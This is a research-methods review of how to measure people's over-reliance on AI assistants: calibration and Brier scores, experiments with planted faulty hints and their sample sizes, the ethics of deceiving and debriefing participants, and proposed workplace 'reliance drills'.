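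Someone who rated every right hint 80% and every wrong one 70% would have the same averages but an AUC of 1, because every right hint would be rated higher than every wrong one. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a paper should also report the difference in points.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. For each hint, the researcher writes the confidence as a proportion, subtracts 1 if the hint was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. The eight ratings score 0.185. Someone who ignored the clues and gave every hint 75%, the share of hints that were right, would score 0.1875, so the eight ratings are hardly more accurate than that.

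If p is the share of right hints, simple algebra splits the score into four parts:

Brier score = p(1 − p) + calibration² + variance of the ratings − 2p(1 − p) × discrimination

In the example, that is 0.1875 + 0.0006 + 0.0344 − 0.0375. The first term depends only on the mix of right and wrong hints. The second, which is tiny here, penalizes being overconfident or underconfident on average. The third penalizes variation in the ratings, and the fourth rewards variation that matches whether the hints are right. This person's ratings vary a lot, but so little of that variation matches whether the hints are right that the reward is only slightly larger than the penalty for variation.

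Brier scores from studies with different error rates aren't comparable, because the first part changes with p. Calibration also depends on the error rate. A person who gives every hint an 80% chance of being right is overconfident by 5 points if 75% of the hints are right, overconfident by 30 if half are, and underconfident by 10 if 90% are. The researcher chooses the error rate, and participants usually don't know it, so a large gap may mean only that the assistant was worse than people had reason to expect. Discrimination is fairer to participants, since they can check each hint against the clues whatever the error rate.

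### People who overestimated their LSAT scores

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, measured people's confidence in their own answers. In their first experiment, 246 people answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT using ChatGPT-4o, which they had to message at least once per question. After each question they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. The researchers did not plant any of ChatGPT's errors.

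People got 12.98 questions right on average but thought they had got 16.50. They did better than an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI, who averaged 9.45, and slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.65. Their mean confidence was 82.5 for right answers and 77.0 for wrong ones. The mean AUC was 0.62, about the same as for the eight hints above.

They also overestimated ChatGPT, guessing afterwards that it would have solved 17.74 of the 20 questions alone on average, about four more than it did. The replies vary too widely for a scale that ends at 20, so some people must have entered impossible numbers, but subgroups without that problem gave similar averages. This question is the closest the study came to measuring trust calibration.

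One likely reason is that many people didn't check the chatbot's answers. When asked how they had used it, 145 of the 246 gave answers that the researchers classed as high trust, such as pasting in the questions and accepting the replies. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025), a news item about the research, reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. But people in the first experiment sent 11,944 prompts, or about 2.4 per question, so some must have sent many more than one.

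The second experiment does not fully support the title of that news item. This time Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own group to work without AI and promised everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| | Actual score | Estimated score | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 86.0 | 82.6 | 0.62 |
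| Without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 77.6 | 73.0 | 0.61 |

People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 points and people without it by 3.9. ChatGPT raised actual and estimated scores by about the same amount, so it made people more confident without making their estimates less accurate. The first experiment had suggested a larger effect, but its comparison group came from someone else's study.

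ChatGPT seemed to change who misjudged their score. Without AI, weak solvers usually misjudge themselves more than strong ones, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, the weakest quarter still overestimated their scores more than the strongest quarter, but in the researchers' statistical model, overconfidence shared by everyone could explain the difference. In both experiments, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated slightly more, with correlations of about 0.2.

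The amount of overestimation would probably differ with a current model. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reports that a language model correctly answered every question on an officially released LSAT. Someone who copied that model's answers and guessed a score of 17 out of 20 would be underestimating their score.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that AI answers made people more overconfident. Participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and stated how likely they were to be right. They could then revise both replies, either after seeing a language model's answer or, in a control group, without any advice. People working alone were only slightly overconfident at the start, as they got 66% of the questions right and put their chance of being right at 70%.

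Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by roughly six points but raised confidence more, so overconfidence rose by 4.2 points. When people also saw how confident the model was, overconfidence rose by 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy. People who had been less sure of their first answer accounted for most of these changes. The LSAT participants had less room to become more overconfident, because even those without AI overestimated their scores by about 20 percentage points.

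### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People can also show low confidence by declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked each person six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

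In the first experiment, people in the AI group could send each question to the live model, which failed to reply to about 10% of requests. The next three experiments used recorded wrong answers, which people could ask to see. In the last one, a recorded answer appeared automatically with every question. Half the participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for "I don't know".

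| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
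| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

"I don't know" answers almost disappeared whenever AI advice was available, whether or not people asked for it. In the fourth experiment, without payment, the share of wrong answers rose from 38% to 92%. About 34 points of that increase came from fewer "I don't know" answers and the other 20 from fewer correct answers, so the advice also led people to get some questions wrong that they would have got right alone.

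Paying for accuracy helped people with AI a little, raising the share of their answers that were right by 5 to 7 percentage points. They also asked for advice less often. In the third experiment, they asked 4.53 times out of six when paid for accuracy, compared with 5.27 otherwise. They said "I don't know" about six points more often in the third and fourth experiments, which repeated the payment rule with every question. In the second, which stated the rule only once, they said it hardly more often. The researchers had expected AI to weaken the effect of payment on how often people said "I don't know", but found no clear sign of that.

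Even with payment, people with AI answered far more often than they should have. Applying the payment rule to the percentages in the fourth experiment gives a loss of about 39 cents per person over the six questions with AI, compared with about 4 cents without it.

Only the second experiment measured confidence, and it asked about people's own answers. Without AI or payment, mean confidence was 29.6 and people got 28% right, so their confidence nearly matched their accuracy on average. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%, so people were overconfident by about 66 points. Payment raised confidence to 37.7 without AI but left it almost unchanged with AI, at 73.5. Shaw and Nave also found that people who consulted the study's chatbot became more confident even when it was wrong. Bo and colleagues found that people sometimes became more confident after wrongly following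 or rejecting advice.

The 66-point gap depends heavily on the choice of questions. If the AI had been right about three-quarters of the time and people had followed it just as readily, their confidence would have been about right. Because the experiments included almost no correct advice, Marcoccia and colleagues also couldn't test whether people would trust correct answers more than wrong ones.

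Asking people to rate their confidence may also have changed their behaviour. In the second experiment, unpaid people without AI said "I don't know" to 17% of the questions, compared with 32% to 44% in the other four experiments. The researchers suspected that the ratings encouraged guessing, so they dropped them from the later experiments. A puzzle study could test this by asking only a random half of the participants for ratings.

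These questions tested knowledge rather than deduction, so people who didn't remember the film had no clues to check and could either admit it or trust the AI. In the seating puzzle, "I don't know" means the person ran out of time or patience. The AI's effect may be smaller there, but the option is still worth offering. Participants could gain a point for each correct seat, lose one for each wrong seat and score zero for each empty seat. They would then do best by filling a seat only when they were more than 50% sure of it.

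### Following trust from puzzle to puzzle

Researchers have to measure trust repeatedly to see how an error changes it. Srinivasan and Thomason did this over 30 problems. Some participants answered school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. The experiment used a two-stage design and a simulated AI that also showed a confidence level. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task.

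The trust rating after one problem predicted what people did on the next. When doctors reported high trust, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the groups, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was 0.80 to 0.95.

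The researchers averaged all the decisions made at each trust level before calculating those correlations, so the correlations look stronger than they would for any one person. People who were more trusting also made more of the decisions at high trust levels, so part of the pattern reflects differences between people rather than changes in one person's trust.

Srinivasan and Thomason then used the ratings to decide when to intervene. Over-reliance fell when the AI gave reasons against its own answer, or when people had to wait ten seconds before deciding, but only at moments when their trust was above 8. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers instead of asking people to rate it. Their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the reported ratings, so the record can't replace asking people.

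A puzzle study can ask the same trust question after every puzzle and compare the ratings just before and just after a faulty hint. If the study randomly gives some people the faulty Anna-and-Ben hint at puzzle 10 and others the correct one, the difference between the two groups' changes in trust is the effect of the faulty hint. Later ratings show how many correct hints it takes for trust to recover.

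An error can lower participants' trust only if they notice it or are told about it. Someone who follows the faulty hint, submits a wrong order and never learns the solution has no reason to trust the assistant less, and may even trust it more because the hint seemed to save them work. This fits the results of Park and colleagues, whose participants often missed omissions and lost less trust after them than after contradictions.

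The average drop in trust therefore depends on both how many people notice an error and how much trust they lose. If 40% of people notice and their trust falls by 3 points, the average falls by 1.2. It falls by the same amount if 80% notice and their trust falls by 1.5. The researcher can separate these cases only by also measuring who noticed the error, and these people may differ from the rest in skill or general suspicion.

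Srinivasan and Thomason avoided this problem by revealing every right answer. In a puzzle study, doing so would teach people to watch for faulty hints. As a compromise, the researcher can wait until participants finish puzzle 10, then tell a random half of them that the hint for that puzzle was wrong and which clue it broke, and give no other feedback. The researcher can then compare how the two halves rate later hints. If the informed half lose confidence mainly in wrong hints, they have become better at checking, but if they lose it equally in right and wrong hints, they have only become more suspicious.

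## Sample size, deception and how far the results carry over

Before recruiting anyone, a researcher has to estimate how many answers it would take to detect the effect of the faulty hints. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, accuracy was 45.8% without AI and 31.5% with faulty advice. If a puzzle experiment produced the same fall, the number of answers needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

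p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the hints had no effect, about one experiment in 20 would find a significant difference by chance. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the experiment would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.464 ÷ 0.02045, or about 178 answers per group.

That is enough only if every answer comes from a different person. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, because a good solver gets most puzzles right. A second answer therefore adds less information than an answer from someone new. To correct for this, the researcher multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of scored answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With six answers per person and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2, so the study needs about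 356 answers per group, or 60 people. If the correlation were 0.4, it would need about 90 people per group.

The rotation described earlier, in which everyone solves some puzzles without a hint and some with a faulty one, needs fewer people. A good solver does better on both kinds of puzzle, so differences in ability largely cancel out. With two scored puzzles of each kind and the same correlation, 178 × (1 − 0.2) ÷ 2 gives about 72 people in total. This assumes the hints mislead everyone equally, so 72 is a minimum.

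Testing a remedy takes far more people than detecting the accuracy lost to faulty hints. Suppose a researcher warns a randomly chosen group and wants to know whether the warning halves that loss. The effect to detect is then half as large, which quadruples the required sample. Comparing the losses of two separate groups quadruples it again, so the study needs more than 1,100 people.

For more complicated designs, researchers can simulate the experiment many times with invented data and count how often the analysis finds the effect. *Tailored to you* ran 5,000 simulations and chose 380 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations at least 90% of the time.

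### Why more people can't replace more puzzles

If 5,000 people saw only the faulty hint about Anna and Ben, the researcher would know precisely how often people follow that hint. But another faulty hint might mislead twice as many people or hardly anyone. The puzzles in a study are a sample of items, just as photographs of faces are in other studies. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain that researchers who use such samples usually want conclusions that apply to other people and other items.

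Suppose faulty hints lower accuracy by 14.3 points on average, and the loss varies between puzzles with a standard deviation of 10 points. With unlimited participants, the researcher would know the exact loss on each puzzle tested. But the average over two puzzles would still typically differ from the average over all such puzzles by about 7 points (10 ÷ √2), and the chance of detecting an overall loss would be only about 52%. With six puzzles, the typical error falls to about 4 points and the chance of detection rises to about 94%. These figures are optimistic because they assume the researcher already knows how much the loss varies between puzzles.

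Using so few tasks limits several of the studies described earlier. *Tailored to you* measured over-reliance in 992 people, but all of them were thinking of uses for a paperclip. Bo and colleagues used two LSAT questions. A researcher can avoid the problem without lengthening the session by writing 24 puzzles and giving each person a random six. A replication should also use new puzzles. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that repeating the original items can't show whether the result depended on those particular items, and that the new set often has to be larger than the original.

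A mixed-effects model takes both kinds of variation into account. For each answer, it predicts the log-odds of being correct (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) as a sum of six parts:

- a baseline
- the average effect of a faulty hint
- the person's general ability
- the puzzle's general easiness
- how much more or less than average faulty hints affect this person
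- how much more or less than average this puzzle's faulty hint misleads people

The model treats both the people and the puzzles as samples from larger populations. Treating the puzzles this way is the easiest part to leave out and the most important for generalising. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that all faulty hints are equally misleading, and makes the margin of error too small. With only two or three puzzles, the researcher can't reliably estimate how much the hints differ in this respect, and should report each puzzle separately and not generalise to others.

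### What to decide before seeing the data

Researchers can score over-reliance in so many ways that one of the scores may well look interesting by chance. Preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data, prevents them from choosing a score afterwards. A plan for the seating-puzzle study could contain these rules:

- Exclude people who fail both attention checks, but nobody because of how they responded to a hint.
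- Use accuracy without a hint minus accuracy with a faulty hint as the main measure, and treat all other scores as secondary.
- Keep people who never open the assistant in the group to which they were randomly assigned, and estimate the effect on those who did open it only as a second analysis.
- Stop recruiting at the planned number, whatever the results look like by then.

Someone who accepts an absurd hint may seem inattentive but actually be over-relying on the AI, which is what the study is trying to measure. It's therefore safest to exclude people before they see any hints. *Tailored to you* dropped 82 people before the first session, mostly because they had left many questions blank or given nearly the same answer throughout. It later dropped only seven for failing both attention checks.

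*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, counted reliance as appropriate when people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Reliance was appropriate in 61.8% of cases when people saw only the AI's overall advice, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. But the groups differed only in how often they followed the AI, not in how well they told right advice from wrong. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, higher than any of the groups. A study of over-reliance therefore shouldn't use this combined score as its main measure.

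Plans can change as long as the paper reports the changes. *Tailored to you* replaced several planned models with one combined model and explained why. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) preregistered three of its four studies and labelled every analysis in the remaining study as exploratory.

### What to tell participants

An experiment with planted errors has to hide which hints are wrong, but researchers differ in how much else they reveal. The consent form for the conspiracy experiments warned people that information in the study might be inaccurate. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) knew they would see AI responses, but not that the researchers had deliberately made some of them false. The prepared responses also appeared as if being typed, to imitate a live model. The consent form for *Behavioral Indicators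 of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* said only that the study was about how people interact with a language model.

Leaving something out is different from saying something false. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), the researchers told participants that every answer and explanation came from an AI, even when a person had written it. A puzzle study can mostly avoid false statements. Researchers can truthfully tell participants that "the assistant can make mistakes", though participants will assume the mistakes are accidental. The consent form can add that the researchers will explain some details only at the end of the study. If people wrote the hints, calling the helper an AI would be false, so the researchers could have a model write the hints or call the helper "a computer assistant".

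*Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), a paper on experiments with social media bots, notes that academic fields disagree widely about deception. The code of ethics of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, forbids it on a conservative reading. University ethics committees have nevertheless accepted studies that involve deception. MIT's committee classed the experiment by Danry and colleagues as a "benign behavioral intervention", a category exempt from full review. The University of St. Gallen's committee approved the experiment in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), in which researchers deliberately misled participants about whether they had AI support. The researchers explained the deception afterwards and gave participants another chance to withdraw consent.

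According to *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, experimental economists object to deception mainly because it can damage other experiments, rather than because it can harm participants. Once people expect tricks, they may behave differently even in studies that involve no deception. This is a serious concern for online experiments, where the same people take part in study after study.

One reply is that economists have left out information in influential field experiments, so the objection applies mainly to false statements. Another is that real assistants make mistakes, so someone who leaves a puzzle study expecting AI errors hasn't learned anything false. But that person may have learned to expect errors planted by researchers, and may check the next study's assistant much more carefully than an ordinary chatbot. Honest debriefing makes this worse because it tells people that the wrong hints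 were deliberate. Researchers can at least exclude anyone who took part in their earlier hint studies and ask the others whether they have been in a similar one.

### Debriefing and pay

Participants should learn at the end which hints were wrong and why. Danry and colleagues told people that some of the AI's feedback was "simply deceptive", but the message they quote doesn't identify which feedback that was. The debriefing text in *Tailored to you* mentioned the risk of accepting incorrect information from an AI, but it didn't say that the researchers had planted ten impossible suggestions. In the conspiracy experiments, everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory went through a structured correction before leaving.

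For the seating puzzle, the correction is short:

"We gave you a wrong hint on purpose when we said Anna and Ben take seats 3 and 4. No clue puts Eve before Anna, and the hint would leave Cara and Eve side by side, which breaks clue 4. The right order is Cara-Anna-Ben-Eve-Dan."

Mistaken beliefs about Eve's seat will hardly harm anyone, but some people may leave thinking that they are bad at puzzles or that all assistants are this unreliable. In the debriefing, researchers can explain that the hints were designed to look right and that the error rate was artificial. People who quit early need this explanation too. *Tailored to you* sent it as a private message to everyone who had completed at least one session.

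If correct answers earn a bonus, people lose money when they believe a hint that the researchers made wrong. *Tailored to you* solved this by paying everyone the full bonus whatever they answered. But that makes the promise of payment for performance untrue, and later participants who hear about it may not take such promises seriously. It is better to tell participants that some puzzles count towards the bonus, without saying which, and then count only the puzzles without wrong hints. Participants still have a reason to try on every puzzle, and the statement is true.

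People should also be able to withdraw their data without losing pay. The debriefing form in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) told participants that the predictions they had seen were random and that they might not receive a bonus if they withdrew. This pressures people to leave their data in just after they learn that the researchers misled them. If people who feel foolish about following the hints withdraw more often, the study will underestimate over-reliance. In *Tailored to you*, only one participant asked the researchers to remove their data.

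### What could distort the results

Participants who suspect a trick will probably check more hints than usual, which makes over-reliance look lower than it is. After the last puzzle, the researcher can ask what people thought the study was about, and only then whether they suspected that some hints were deliberately wrong. *Behavioral Indicators* used more direct items, which also belong at the end. It asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the system was deceptive or that they were suspicious of its intent. People who caught an error may say afterwards that they had suspected a trick all along, so the researcher should keep everyone in the main analysis and also report the results without those who said they were suspicious.

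Instructions can push the result the other way. *Behavioral Indicators* told people to complete the tasks with the chatbot and take the experiment seriously, or their pay might be reduced. It also set the difficulty and time limits so that people would need the chatbot to finish. Someone who follows wrong advice in these conditions may be obeying the researcher rather than trusting the AI, so over-reliance will probably look too high. A study could test this by telling a random half of participants to use the assistant and telling the rest that they may use it as much or as little as they like. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* introduced its AI in a neutral tone to avoid raising people's expectations.

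Low stakes probably increase over-reliance as well, because a wrong seating order has almost no consequences for the participant. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, and a puzzle study can vary the bonus in the same way. But how people behave for a 50-cent bonus is a poor guide to how they make decisions about patients or court cases. *Behavioral Indicators* suggests that people may sometimes defer to an AI more when the stakes are high, because they can then blame it for a mistake.

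The planted errors are also much more frequent than those most assistants would make on puzzles this easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues made one in five suggestions wrong, even during practice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gave people final answers as advice on logical-reasoning tasks, and two in every six were wrong. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people chose medicines for imaginary aliens, and the AI recommended a wrong medicine 20% of the time and a second-best one another 20%. The study counted agreeing with either recommendation as over-reliance.

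Since rare errors are probably harder to catch, these experiments may understate the share of wrong hints that people would follow in ordinary use. But participants also see far more wrong hints, so they will make more mistakes per session. Researchers can assign people at random to different error rates, but they can't go as low as real rates because the experiment would need too many hints. If one hint in 1,000 were wrong, collecting 300 responses to wrong hints would take 300,000 hints.

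Online participants may also paste the puzzle into a chatbot of their own. If they do this equally often in every group and the chatbot is always right, the faulty hints will seem less harmful than they are. With 20% of people doing it, a real loss of 14.3 points would appear as about 11.4. But people without hints have more reason to look for outside help. If 20% of the control group used a perfect chatbot and nobody else did, control accuracy would rise from 45.8% to 56.6%, and the apparent loss would grow to about 25 points.

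*Tailored to you* asked people not to consult anything outside the window during its over-reliance task. It also repeated its analyses adjusting for how often people said they used AI elsewhere, and its conclusion about over-reliance didn't change. However, general AI use is weak evidence of whether someone used a chatbot during that task. Researchers can also record when people leave the page, promise that admitting to outside help won't affect their pay, and compare the results with those of a smaller group that solves the puzzles under supervision.

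### From puzzles to work

People at work may check AI advice more carefully than puzzle participants because they know the subject and their mistakes have consequences. But they may check less because they are busy, have used the same assistant for months and can't always find the facts to test its advice. Few jobs put all the relevant information on one screen, as a seating puzzle does.

*AI Knows Best?* compared tutors with people recruited online on the same tutoring decisions. The online participants over-relied more on average, including when the AI gave only a label or highlighted part of the text. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the gap doesn't seem to come simply from tutors knowing more of the answers. They also did not differ significantly when the AI gave its reasoning in writing. Rates from an online sample may therefore be too high for people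 doing their own job, at least with some kinds of advice. But only the participants differed in this comparison, and both groups worked on an experimental task.

To find out whether puzzles predict behaviour at work, researchers could give the same employees faulty hints in puzzles and faulty advice in their jobs, then see whether the people who followed one also followed the other. None of the studies described here did this. Comparisons between conditions, such as whether people follow fewer faulty hints when the hints are easier to check, seem more likely to carry over to work than the rate at which people follow faulty hints.

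### Testing people with the assistant they use at work

Hunter and colleagues propose reliance drills, in which an organisation deliberately makes a working assistant worse to see whether its users notice. Users who reject the bad advice pass, and the organisation flags the others as possibly over-reliant. The drills are modelled on phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own employees fake scam emails.

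They describe five steps, with the example of doctors who use an AI to draft replies to patients:

1. Decide how to impair the AI. The error must not be too obvious, but it must make the advice worse than what the person would produce alone. In the example, any mistake that could harm a patient's health would count.
2. Assess the risk. The email system can block every message during a drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a reply is urgent.
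3. Run the drill. The model adds a small medical error to perhaps one email in 1,000.
4. Check for harm. Investigators correct any mistake that got through, debrief the doctor, and watch for stress or excessive distrust of the AI.
5. Correct over-reliance. This begins with telling the doctor about the mistake. Training or changes to the way decisions are made can follow if the problem persists or is widespread.

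The right balance between realism and safety depends on whether the organisation can stop the drill before it does damage. Unannounced drills during normal work best show how people behave, but Hunter and colleagues rule them out for nuclear command and control, where they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. They also warn that employees may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. The concern about rejecting good advice is close to the economists' objection, except that here the distrust would affect people's work.

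Drills avoid some of the problems of puzzle experiments, because the stakes are real and planted errors can be rare. But when errors are rare, it is hard to judge how well any one person catches them. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would get about 12 drills a year. If the doctor caught nine of them, or 75%, the margin of error would be about 25 points. A single failed drill is even weaker evidence, since someone who catches 80% of errors will fail one drill in five.

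A failed drill also doesn't prove over-reliance under Hunter and colleagues' own strict definition, because nobody knows what the doctor would have written without the AI. An organisation could estimate this by having some doctors, chosen at random, answer the same emails without a draft. It should also count how often doctors reject sound drafts, for the same reason that a puzzle study scores responses to correct hints.

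Hunter and colleagues report no field results, but they outline a trial to test whether drills work. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two drill questions, followed by feedback on how they did. The advice on the drill questions would be deliberately wrong, and those questions wouldn't count towards the students' scores. A possible fourth group would get the same wrong advice without feedback, to help separate the effect of the feedback from that of the errors.

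Hunter and colleagues suggest measuring over-reliance by counting the questions on which students working alone do better than each group with AI. With about 50 students per group, the unaided group would do better on many questions by chance even if the AI made no difference. A mixed-effects model of the individual answers would use the data better. The one or two drill questions are there to change behaviour, so over-reliance has to be measured on the other questions, and the trial would need enough of those on which the AI's ordinary advice was wrong.
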